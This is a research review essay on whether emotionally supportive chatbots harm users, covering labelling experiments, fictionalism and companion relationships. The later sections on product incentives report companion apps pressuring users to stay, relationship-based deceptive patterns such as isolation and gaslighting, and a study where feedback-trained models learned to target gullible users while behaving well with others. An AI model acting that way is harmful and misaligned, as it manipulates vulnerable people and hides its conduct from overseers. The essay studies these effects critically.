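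- In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, about 110 people talked to the same counselling chatbot. Those who knew it was an AI rated its support at 6.34 on average, against 7.12 among those who thought it was human, a gap of about half a standard deviation. When the second group learned the truth, they lowered their ratings of a conversation they had already had.
- Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate relationship advice. In their first experiment, with 641 participants in the final sample, the label made no significant difference, but nearly a third of the original recruits could not recall which label they had seen. The second, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. The AI label then lowered ratings of quality (d = 0.26) and of how far the author seemed to share the person's feelings (d = 0.21). These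 participants were judging advice meant for someone else, which may have muted the effect.

Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, has proposed an explanation in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). Sympathy from another person helps you predict how they will treat you, because someone who makes an effort for you now will probably do so again. A chatbot's sympathy takes no effort, so it predicts little. If Perry is right, feeling heard is partly a prediction about the relationship, and comfort and expectation are harder to separate than the defenders suppose.

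But the penalty also poses a problem for the mismatch argument. People who discount a chatbot's sympathy when they learn its source are not treating it quite like a friend's, and the more they discount it, the less reason they have to be disappointed.

### How the defenders reply

Their simplest answer is that people value a reply less when they think an AI wrote it, but still value it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared replies from ChatGPT and from physicians, and varied what readers believed about the source. Readers rated a reply as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, but ChatGPT's replies scored higher under either belief. Festor and colleagues likewise found in their second experiment that the advantage of AI-written advice in overall quality (d = 0.53) was about twice the penalty for the AI label. Better wording can therefore make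 up for the lower opinion of an AI source, even when replies are accurately labelled. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly balanced in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) used no deception in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In four studies, participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond, and got what they chose. They picked the human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet felt more heard by the AI. In the study closest to ordinary life, 148 people described six situations of their own and later received replies to up to two of them. The AI's lead in that study was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. In an earlier study, the lead was 0.84 points over replies by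 undergraduate research assistants, but it fell to 0.21 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other highly rated writers.

The humans in these studies were all strangers, so the results don't show that a chatbot does better than a friend would. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI for situations that suited it. The preference for humans still needs explaining, because people who wanted only to feel heard would have little reason to prefer the source that is worse at making them feel that way. Wenger and colleagues suggest a general aversion to algorithms, which might fade with experience. Perry's account implies that people also want something that a better-written reply won't provide.

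Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, go further and argue that the AI label can itself help. In their first experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work, listened to a recording of a rude supervisor, and then all heard the same supportive message. People who thought the message came from an AI worried less about being judged than those who thought it came from a coworker (d = 0.44), and felt less anxious (d = 0.57). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a third label, a stranger from a support hotline. The AI label again reduced anxiety (d = 0.30 against both human labels combined). Both experiments date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and used an imagined insult.

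The benefit is harder to find in real exchanges. When 448 people wrote about a bad encounter of their own to either GPT-3.5 or a live stranger, those who wrote to the AI feared judgement less (d = 0.43), but their mood, anxiety and stress were no better. In another experiment, all 294 participants talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot, and those who knew it was an AI rated its support as more effective than those who thought they had reached a trained hotline worker (d = 0.33). Usually, people rate support lower when they know it comes from an AI. Raveendhran and Foulk attribute the reversal to pleasant surprise at a kind reply from an AI, since people expect little empathy from one. Participants in their pilot study rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.7 out of 7, against 6.4 for humans. Alternatively, by late 2024 some participants may have recognised a chatbot's style and felt let down by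 the supposed hotline worker.

If newcomers do expect so little, the mismatch argument cannot apply to them yet. It could still apply to someone who has confided in a companion chatbot every night for a year, and Raveendhran and Foulk say expectations may rise with use.

Users differ in ways the averages don't show. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought a message was kind despite knowing it was automated. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a joint review by defenders and critics including Inzlicht and Perry, accepts most of the facts on each side. It concludes that people rate AI's language higher for empathy, lower those ratings when it is labeled as AI, and still prefer a human.

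### Where the two views predict different things

These experiments mostly measured reactions soon after a brief exchange, as did those of De Freitas and colleagues, who found that an AI companion relieves loneliness in the moment about as well as a person does. The two views imply different outcomes over months. If feeling heard is itself what helps, the users who feel most heard should fare best, and continue to do so even after they have fully accepted that nobody is there. The mismatch argument implies that these users have come to count on the chatbot, so their early comfort should more often turn into disappointment.

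The effect on isolated people is another test of these two views. The defenders would expect them to gain the most, since they often have nobody else to talk to. Under the mismatch argument, they would face the greatest risk, particularly if lonely people are less likely to remind themselves that a machine wrote the reply, as Smith and colleagues suggest.

The views also differ on what a chatbot would lose by never saying "I missed you". If the benefit comes mainly from feeling heard, a developer could delete such lines and keep most of it, as long as the replies still showed an understanding of what the user said. Rubin and colleagues' results hint that this might even suit an honest chatbot, because coming from an AI counted against a reply mainly when it claimed to share the user's feelings.

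## The case that users know it is a fiction or a new kind of bond

Defenders of chatbot support accept that users bring human expectations to a chatbot, but argue that it meets the one that matters. Two other groups deny that users bring those expectations. If either group is right, the mismatch argument fails at its second step. Fictionalists hold that users knowingly take part in make-believe, so they don't take a chatbot's "I'll always be here" as a real promise. Some communication researchers hold that people learn what to expect of machines by using them, and so don't expect a chatbot to behave like a friend.

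### Make-believe with a character that replies

People cry over characters they know are invented. In 1990 the philosopher Kendall Walton explained this by comparing fiction with children's games. When children play doctors, a cup may serve as a stethoscope. Walton calls the cup a prop because it guides what they imagine. A novel is a prop too, so anyone reading Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* has to imagine that its hero, Myshkin, has epilepsy. Imagining these things produces feelings without any false belief. Someone watching a horror film about snakes is frightened but doesn't think anyone is about to be bitten.

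Voinea, Register and colleagues apply this account to chatbots in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). The prop is the text the chatbot generates, which changes with what the user types. They describe a woman called Ayrin who set up ChatGPT as a possessive but sweet boyfriend named Leo. She chose his personality, and ChatGPT made up two other lovers. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said, but she thought his effects on her life were real. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. People interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* often began with a similar disclaimer, but still described their comfort as genuine.

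Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction. If so, a chatbot's "I'll always be here" is a promise only within the story, just as an actor who proposes on stage isn't engaged afterwards. But the second step of the mismatch argument is about what users expect, and a user could still rely on a sentence that, strictly speaking, promised nothing.

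Fictionalists can also explain a chatbot saying "I missed you". Viewers of a long-running series imagine its characters living their lives between episodes, and a chatbot that mentions its week encourages users to do the same. The more users imagine of the character's life while the app is closed, the more they are likely to care about the character.

### Expectations learned from machines

The older "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory holds that people apply to computers the social rules they learned with other people, usually without thinking about it. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) revised this theory by proposing that people, after years of using interactive technology, may also have developed scripts for dealing with it and may apply those just as automatically. In Baldwin's terms, the if-then expectations would come from past dealings with machines.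 For example, a user might expect that if they write at three in the morning, the chatbot will answer, and that if they close the app, nobody will mind.

Some of the 30 people whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed seem to think this way. A ChatGPT user remarked that no human could put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A Replika user liked being able to change the subject abruptly without causing offence. Twelve interviewees believed that the data from their conversations helped the chatbot learn, which is a version of reciprocity suited to a machine.

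Users also applied scripts from human relationships. One woman was heartbroken when her Replika said it wanted a week or two away from her. She pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. Her distress would make sense in any relationship, but she could erase the conversation only because Replika is software. Manoli and colleagues conclude that people approached both chatbots with expectations shaped by the variety of human relationships, which counts against the idea that people apply a separate set of rules to machines. Most likely, users have both kinds of script and switch between them.

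Even expectations suited to machines can go unmet. Someone whose AI companion has always answered and never left in two years has good reason to expect it to be there tomorrow, but the company can still shut it down. If people do form separate expectations for machines, they may avoid disappointment that a companion doesn't feel care for them, yet they can still lose what it reliably provided.

### Inside the magic circle

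*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on make-believe. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the researchers interviewed 30 people, mostly women, who were in romantic or intimate relationships with AI. Ten also had a human partner. The interviews lasted between 40 minutes and three hours. The researchers recruited mainly through the Chinese social platform rednote and accepted only people whose posts there documented such a relationship. The lead researchers belong to the culture they studied, and two have tried AI intimacy. That probably made participants more candid, but it may also have made the interpretation more favourable, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge.

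They describe a "magic circle", a term from game studies, within which users choose to treat the relationship as real while knowing that the partner is a language model. One user explained, "You have to play along to feel the magic." Another knew that her partner was a server somewhere and still got butterflies when he asked about her day. A third opened the app only late at night, alone with the lights off, to keep the outside world away.

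Some users changed the story to explain the technology's failures. One woman's chatbot partner lost track of their history because the conversation had grown longer than the model could take in at once. She wrote a car crash and amnesia into the plot so that she wouldn't have to admit the real cause. She knew what had gone wrong, so it's hard to call her deceived.

Playing along also took emotional work that some users had not asked for. One man's AI went quiet whenever he mentioned going out with close female friends, and he felt guilty, as if he were betraying the AI. Another participant's AI asked whether she would stay interested for a year, two years, or only until a more advanced model came along. Pang and colleagues call this an emotional load. The user comes for an easy relationship and then has to soothe a partner who acts jealous or insecure.

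When the researchers asked participants how they would describe the relationship, 12 called it virtual, four called it real, six said it was both, and eight said it had begun as virtual and become real. Those who called it virtual had a median of four months' experience with AI, compared with about 16 months for those who described a shift. People may come to see the relationship as less fictional the longer they use AI. But people who never take the relationship seriously may also lose interest and leave, and interviews at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

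Pang and colleagues conclude that the AI amplifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. One woman had modelled her AI on a violent ex-boyfriend, gradually reshaped it into a supportive partner, and said she had become calmer at work. Another said she had grown more selfish. Her therapist had first suggested talking to an AI and later advised her not to rely on it too much. Eight participants said they had become less inclined to engage with friends and family. These cases fit the conclusion, but participants described their earlier state in hindsight and the study had no comparison group, so one could find something the AI might have amplified in almost any case.

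### Loving what one doubts

Manoli and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how often users love a chatbot while doubting that it can feel. The respondents were 101 users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users rated their love for the chatbot 6.61 on average, against 2.44 among ChatGPT users (d = 1.31). Yet only 27.7% of the Replika users thought that any existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering.

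The figures don't quite show that most of these people loved something they believed had no feelings, because they are group results and the love may be concentrated among those who believed it had them. Replika users also rated their own chatbot's sentience well above how ChatGPT users rated theirs (5.43 against 2.14), so many of them may have been less sceptical about their own companion than about AI in general.

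About half of the 15 Replika users interviewed credited their companion with genuinely humanlike qualities, and the rest were torn. One divorced man considered his Replika his wife, and the couple had a virtual baby on the way, but he called that world "make-believe" and said he was "not ready" to believe that she had thoughts and emotions. Manoli and colleagues call this bounded personhood, in which people feel real intimacy with a chatbot but do not grant it the standing of a person.

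This is a problem for fictionalists, whose account works best for users who are sure that nobody is there. People say "not ready" when they haven't made up their minds. Thoughtful people do wonder whether there is somebody behind a chatbot's words, while no reader of *The Idiot* wonders whether Myshkin exists.

### Feeling obliged to a program

These interviews can test a prediction of fictionalism. According to *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Neuroscience News' summary of the philosopher Tom Roberts's work, he argues that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it is lonely between conversations. In his view, they know that little is at stake morally because the character is imaginary.

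Some users fit this description, such as the participant in Pang's study who said that if she got bored she could always switch to another character. Others plainly don't. A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot was alive told Manoli and colleagues that he would still hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it". A Replika user who backs up her chats with her partner at least once a month asked what ethical obligations she had as the partner with a body. Six of Pang's participants deleted the instructions that defined their partners' personalities because they wanted to treat them as independent individuals.

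The clearest test comes from people who call the relationship virtual. One was the man who felt guilty about his female friends. Another was a woman who compared her AI to a host hired at a bar and said, "I know he doesn't have genuine feelings." But she also described companies' sudden changes to their models as "a murder", and was among five participants who said that losing their partner would be a bereavement. Another woman who called her relationship virtual felt as though an update had replaced her lover with "a customer service representative wearing his face". A person can therefore believe that a chatbot is a program and still feel obliged to it or bereaved by its loss, as the teenagers' posts on Reddit also suggested. These cases are few and all come from committed users, so they can't show how common this is.

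Fictionalists can easily explain grief, since readers often mourn characters. Guilt is harder to explain. A reader may pity Myshkin but can't neglect him, because nothing the reader does will affect him, whereas a user can ignore or delete a chatbot, and it may respond as if hurt. Fictionalists could answer that the guilt is part of the pretence, and that a child who tucks in a teddy bear every night is also doing something real for the sake of a pretence. That seems right for some users, but less so for the woman with the backups, who was asking in earnest what she owed.

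One woman interviewed in Pang's study knew that her AI couldn't keep the promises he made, and scolded him for making them. Another interviewee imagined marrying somebody else one day, and his AI replied, "I will always be here waiting for you." He called it a breaking point, asking, "How can she be unreal?" He also said that abandoning her would be irresponsible. He regards the relationship as real, so he isn't an example of feeling without belief. He seems to have taken the reply as a promise and felt bound in return, which is what the mismatch argument predicts and fictionalists deny.

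### Where the comparison with fiction fails

A reader of Dostoevsky cannot change Myshkin's fate, but a chatbot's story depends on what the user says, and much of that is true. When the hypothetical woman tells the chatbot she is relieved that her mother died, the death and the relief are real, and only the listener is imaginary. Advice about her brother can lead her to phone him or give up on him. It is hard to say where the story stops when an AI partner uses data from a user's smartwatch to scold her for overworking, as happened to one of Pang's participants.

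Users can be hurt by a chatbot's reply even when they wrote its instructions themselves. Another participant modelled her AI on a man who had rejected her, and wrote in its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked whether she could be his girlfriend, the AI said no, and she felt that the real man had rejected her again.

Memory and the lack of an ending widen the difference between a companion and a novel over time. A companion's stored conversations are partly a record of the user's own life, so they are harder to replace than a lost copy of a novel. They also have no last page. One woman told Pang and colleagues that her partner had become part of her reality through the accumulation of a hundred good mornings, not through any single moment. The woman with the lights off had to set her own limits, which a book already has, by keeping the app for late at night.

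Users who know that a companion is an AI may not know what strategies it follows. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day. The participants knew that Day was an AI, but not that it followed particular conversational strategies. When the researchers revealed the strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. Users can therefore consent to the pretence in general and still object to strategies hidden in it.

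Most critics of fictionalism don't dispute that users engage in make-believe. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the theory offers insight but argue that it doesn't resolve the ethical worries about dependency and exploitation. Voinea and colleagues defend the theory but don't use it to excuse the companies. Character.AI warns users that everything its characters say is made up. But unlike a novelist, a chatbot company can monitor how people use its product and change it while they are still using it. Voinea and colleagues argue that this control, together with designs that blur fiction and reality, makes companies morally responsible for harms they could broadly have foreseen.

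## The case that product incentives cause the harm

The third rival view holds that the harm comes from companies using their control over a companion to keep people talking. Its defenders can accept that chatbots invite human expectations and fail to meet them. But they deny that this failure causes the harm, so they think the mismatch argument fails at its fourth step. In their view, warmth does little harm until somebody builds or trains a product to keep people using it.

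Suppose the invented woman whose mother died says goodnight to a chatbot. One chatbot might say it hopes she sleeps well. Another might say, "Already? I was about to tell you what I think is really going on with your brother." Both replies are friendly and neither makes a promise the chatbot will break, but the second may keep her awake for another hour of use, which benefits the company.

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and paid extras, all of which reward longer use (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*). The incentive is probably weaker where customers pay a flat monthly fee, because each additional message adds to the company's computing costs without bringing in revenue, though the company still wants customers to renew.

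Product incentives can shape a chatbot in two ways. A company can deliberately design it to encourage attachment, for instance by charging for intimacy, having a character plead with users not to leave, or letting it discourage other relationships. The company can also train a model on signs that users liked a reply, which may make the model warmer and more flattering without anyone intending it. Such a trained habit is harder to correct than a scripted plea because the company has to notice it first.

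### What companions say when users leave

De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies did. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. Its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit.

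| App | Adverts | Paid extras | Farewell replies using emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

About a third of the pressuring replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In others, the chatbot's character described physically stopping the user from leaving.

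Flourish's record fits the incentives view, but it is only one app and, unlike the others, it was designed for mental health. Among the other five, adverts don't predict the result, since the apps that carry them include the two worst and the best. Character.AI's users write its characters, so some of the clingy replies there may reflect a user's idea of how a character such as a jealous boyfriend would behave. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, developers' instructions or something else produced these replies.

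One experiment tested whether such lines keep people talking. In it, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built to resemble a companion app, then sent a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five lines taken from the audit, and people could then leave or continue. After the plain goodbye, they sent a further 0.23 messages on average and stayed 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" had a smaller effect, at 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

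Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five lines, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and three-quarters of those people had repeated that they were leaving. The lines therefore kept people talking after they had chosen to leave. An extra minute or so is not yet harm, and De Freitas and colleagues say psychological harm remains to be studied.

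In a follow-up experiment, the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This favours the incentives view, because people can be curious about an unfinished thought without expecting the chatbot to act like a friend. Guilt explained none of the effect in the first experiment. But the researchers had doubted that such a brief interaction would produce much guilt, so we can infer little from this result about the Replika users who felt guilty after months of conversation.

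Competition might discourage some of these tactics. When another group read the replies, those who saw the plea said they would be more likely to stop using the app than those who saw a neutral reply. Those who saw the "one more thing" line reported no such increase. If people act as they say they would, clingy companions will lose companies some users, but the line that holds users longest will not.

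### Seven ways to exploit a relationship

Designers have long used deceptive patterns, such as countdown timers that hurry shoppers into buying. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe a newer kind that exploits "the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to serve the product's interests over the user's. They drew on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI personas. They name seven patterns:

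- Baiting users, by starting arguments or inventing drama.
- Isolating users, by steering them towards the chatbot and away from other people.
- Manufacturing intimacy, by making confessions or treating ordinary remarks as brave ones.
- Endless coaxing, by finishing each reply with another question or offer.
- Soliciting care, by asking users to look after the chatbot as if it had a person's needs.
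- Excessive validation, by praising or agreeing with users regardless of merit.
- Gaslighting, by making users doubt their own judgement and defer to the chatbot's.

Baiting has the clearest connection to money. Users said their companion accused them of not really loving it, and one explained that arguments quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". People want to make up after a quarrel, so a company whose product starts one can charge users for the messages they need to resolve it.

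In an example of isolation, a companion offered to help a user find a way to get their parents out of town for a while. Another said that parents always get in the way. A company could profit if users came to see the chatbot as their only support, but Hiniker and colleagues don't show that anyone designed these replies for that purpose. They acknowledge that such patterns can also be by-products of training.

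The paper takes a position and gives no figures for how common the patterns are. Some categories are also broad. One example of isolation is a chatbot telling a user that it is there to listen and offer support, which is what defenders of chatbot support want it to do. By the paper's definition, that sentence is deceptive only if it serves the product at the user's expense, which is hard to judge from the sentence alone.

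### Training on what users like

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, has published unusually direct evidence of a business optimising for the time users spend. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model, a second model that scores replies, to predict signs of engagement such as whether the user would keep talking. The chatbot drafted several replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. In live tests this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the rate at which users returned by more than 30%. Nobody had to write pleas for users to stay, because the system could select any reply that kept people typing. Yet two years later, of the five apps that pressured users who said goodbye, Chai did so least often. It may have changed its methods by then, or long conversations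 may not depend on pressuring people who are trying to leave.

Other companies train on approval, such as a tap on a thumbs-up button. Users give it within moments of reading a reply, but the consequences of bad advice may take weeks to appear. If a chatbot assures the grieving woman that her brother is selfish, she may approve at once and regret it after she stops speaking to him, but the training data will contain only the approval. A model trained this way learns to comfort and agree, even when disagreement would serve the user better.

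Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this argument on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small safety-trained model and rewarded it when the users approved of its replies. Some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users would reward such replies, the model learned to identify those users from hints that they were gullible or overdependent, and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. The experiment shows that training a model on user approval can lead it to exploit vulnerable people, but simulations can't show how often this happens in real products.

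OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because it did well in trials with users. In the tests that measured what users liked, the flattery had counted as an improvement. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

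Training a model for approval can have different effects from training it for time spent. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model partly on the heart reactions that users leave on messages. In a live test, the version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone became more cheerful and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. But it asked about half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" nearly four times as often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The training might still have brought people back, since Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

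### Evidence from real conversations

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed 17,822 emotionally charged conversations with AI companions, taken from screenshots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software scored each message for eight emotions. The companions tended to respond with the emotion the user had just expressed. Over a whole conversation, they expressed more love and optimism than the users did, and less anger and disgust. They also went along with 60–70% of sexual or violent messages, though the model that classified these replies matched human judges only 61% of the time.

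Chu and colleagues call this mirroring of users' moods emotional sycophancy and think it may help a bond to form. It might also keep people using an app, but the screenshots can't show that companies trained for it. People mirror one another's moods too, so a model that learned from human writing might do the same without commercial pressure. The sample also favours exchanges striking enough to post.

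Even complete transcripts leave a company's aims uncertain. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Chatbots Accommodate* that their method cannot recover a platform's training objective. In their data, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The model asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions, and it more often set limits or referred them elsewhere when the source of their distress was internal. A product built to prolong conversation should do the opposite, although fewer questions might also mean that the model was less responsive to users.

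Users in another study had the opposite experience. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight kept diaries for four weeks. One complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another told it to stop asking questions, and it sent another message saying it wouldn't bother them. A third said it encouraged her to dissect situations she would otherwise have got over sooner. A man who cut back after talking to it for hours at a time noticed "a little bit of withdrawal".

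These last two cases fit the incentives view better than the mismatch argument. The chatbot gave both people more analysis and comfort than was good for them, rather than disappointing them. Vecchione and colleagues hold companies responsible both for features they design, such as a warm manner, and for flattery that may emerge in training, because the effects are foreseeable.

But the interviews also suggest a cause outside the product. Many participants couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends, and they kept using a chatbot despite seeing the risks because they had few alternatives, which better product incentives would not have changed. The sample was small and self-selected, and the researchers acknowledge that they began with the view that existing governance was inadequate. Participants who blamed the companies' business models were also guessing from the outside.

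### A companion that nobody profits from

Someone who accepts the mismatch argument can reply that the grieving woman could be harmed even if a charity ran her companion. The companion would be free, carry no adverts and not press her to keep talking at bedtime. It would still tell her that it cares and will always be there, though it probably doesn't care and the charity might run out of money next year. She might come to rely on a promise that the companion cannot keep, even though nobody had tried to exploit her. A law against manipulating users into staying when they say goodbye would not help her.

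Many of the tactics also rely on the expectations that the mismatch argument describes. "Please don't leave, I need you" has little effect on someone who feels they owe a chatbot nothing. Hiniker and colleagues build this into their definition, since a product can exploit the impulse to tend a relationship only in people who feel it. The "one more thing" line and flattery are exceptions, and people can enjoy flattery from almost any source.

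Defenders of the incentives view can answer that the charity can drop "I'll always be here" as soon as it sees the harm, whereas a company that does so may lose customers to a warmer rival. Kirk and colleagues measured a rise in relationship-seeking across 100 models, which fits this account, but developers might also have made models warmer because they thought it helped people. The charity could also cause harm if it trained its companion on thumbs-up ratings, which reward flattery whoever collects them. The incentives view is therefore more convincing as a claim about what developers optimise for than about profit.

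An experiment could test whether the harm comes from product incentives or from relational claims by having people use companions built on the same model for several months. Some companions would make relational claims and others would not, and half of each group would be tuned to prolong use. The most informative condition would be a companion that says it cares but ends the conversation when asked and encourages the user to phone a relative. If its users did as well as those whose companion neither made such claims nor was tuned to prolong use, the incentives view would gain strong support. If they more often felt let down, and were worse off for it, the harm would come from the claims themselves, and changing the business model would not remove it. Kirk and colleagues' experiment provides part of this comparison, outside any commercial companion app.

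## Do relational cues make people treat an AI as a partner?

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues extends a line of research that began in the 1990s, when researchers used desktop computers to study whether people apply social rules to machines. That question is close to the second step of the mismatch argument, that a chatbot's cues activate the expectations people learned from dealing with one another.

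### Good manners towards a desktop computer

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) drew on years of experiments at Stanford to argue that people respond to computers and televisions just as they respond to other people. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on the same machine, and others did so on an identical machine in another room. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks for feedback in person than when someone else asks, and the students treated the computer the same way. They gave it an average rating of 5.6 when answering on the machine that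 had taught them and 4.5 when answering on the other one, even though the computer never called itself "I" or expressed an emotion. But each group had only ten students.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar attributes the earlier result to novelty. In the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly typed documents and emails, so a machine that commented on their work was strange to them. Today's participants may also assume that all computers share data, so they may have been polite on both machines. Age could matter too, since Heyselaar's participants were about 23 on average. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect but older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to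 51.

If novelty explains the original result, social responses to chatbots should also fade as people get used to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will hold for language models for now, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could.

Well before the failed replication, studies had challenged the claim that people treat machines and people alike. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz argued from a structured text conversation that people behave differently with computers than with other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. The safer conclusion from this early work is that people sometimes apply social rules to machines, but usually more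 weakly than to people.

### Trading confidences

Being polite takes little effort, but confiding in someone is often how a relationship starts. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that reciprocity, in which the computer offered some information about itself, affected whether people revealed intimate information to it, as did the order of the questions. In a second experiment, such exchanges also affected how people behaved in later interactions.

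The result resembles Gouldner's norm of reciprocity, in that people responded to a disclosure with one of their own. But the computer's disclosure also gave them an example of the kind of answer expected, so they may have been following the example rather than returning a favour.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested reciprocal disclosure with a language model. In two linked studies, 492 university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers with an unfamiliar partner to questions designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers came either from real students or from a model answering as student characters it had invented. When participants thought they were talking to a person and the questions were personal, they felt closer to their partner after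 reading the model's answers than after reading the real students' answers, apparently because the model disclosed more. Participants who thought the partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but still felt some closeness.

The researchers had prepared all the partner's answers in advance, and none referred to anything the participant had said. Participants thought the exchange was live, but strictly speaking they received no contingent responses. Kleinert and colleagues found that people can feel close to a partner that discloses a good deal without actually responding to them, while ELIZA's users could feel heard by a program that disclosed nothing. Either half of simulated reciprocity, disclosure or responsiveness, can apparently create some sense of connection without the other, at least for a quarter of an hour.

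### A dial for warmth

To find out how relational cues affect people over a longer period, researchers need to vary the cues while keeping the rest of the chatbot the same. They can instruct one chatbot to be warm and another to be formal, but a participant can undo this by asking the formal one to talk like a close friend.

Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, which changes a model's internal calculations. A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer before producing a reply. At one intermediate layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internal workings anyone can modify, the researchers changed each list according to a simple formula:

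h' = h + λv

Here h is the original list and v is the steering vector, a fixed list of the same length. The number λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector to add, and h' is the list the model passes to its next layer. If the lists had only two numbers, with h = (2, −1) and v = (0.4, 0.6), a λ of +0.5 would give h' = (2.2, −0.7), a λ of −0.5 would give (1.8, −1.3), and a λ of 0 would leave h unchanged. The real lists are thousands of numbers long, and no single number in them stands for warmth.

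The researchers trained the vector v on about 16,000 examples. Each example paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. The training adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite.

In the trials, λ took five values from −1 to +1. At +1 the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and acted invested in the user, while at −1 it was cold and formal. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that they perceived a steady increase in relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

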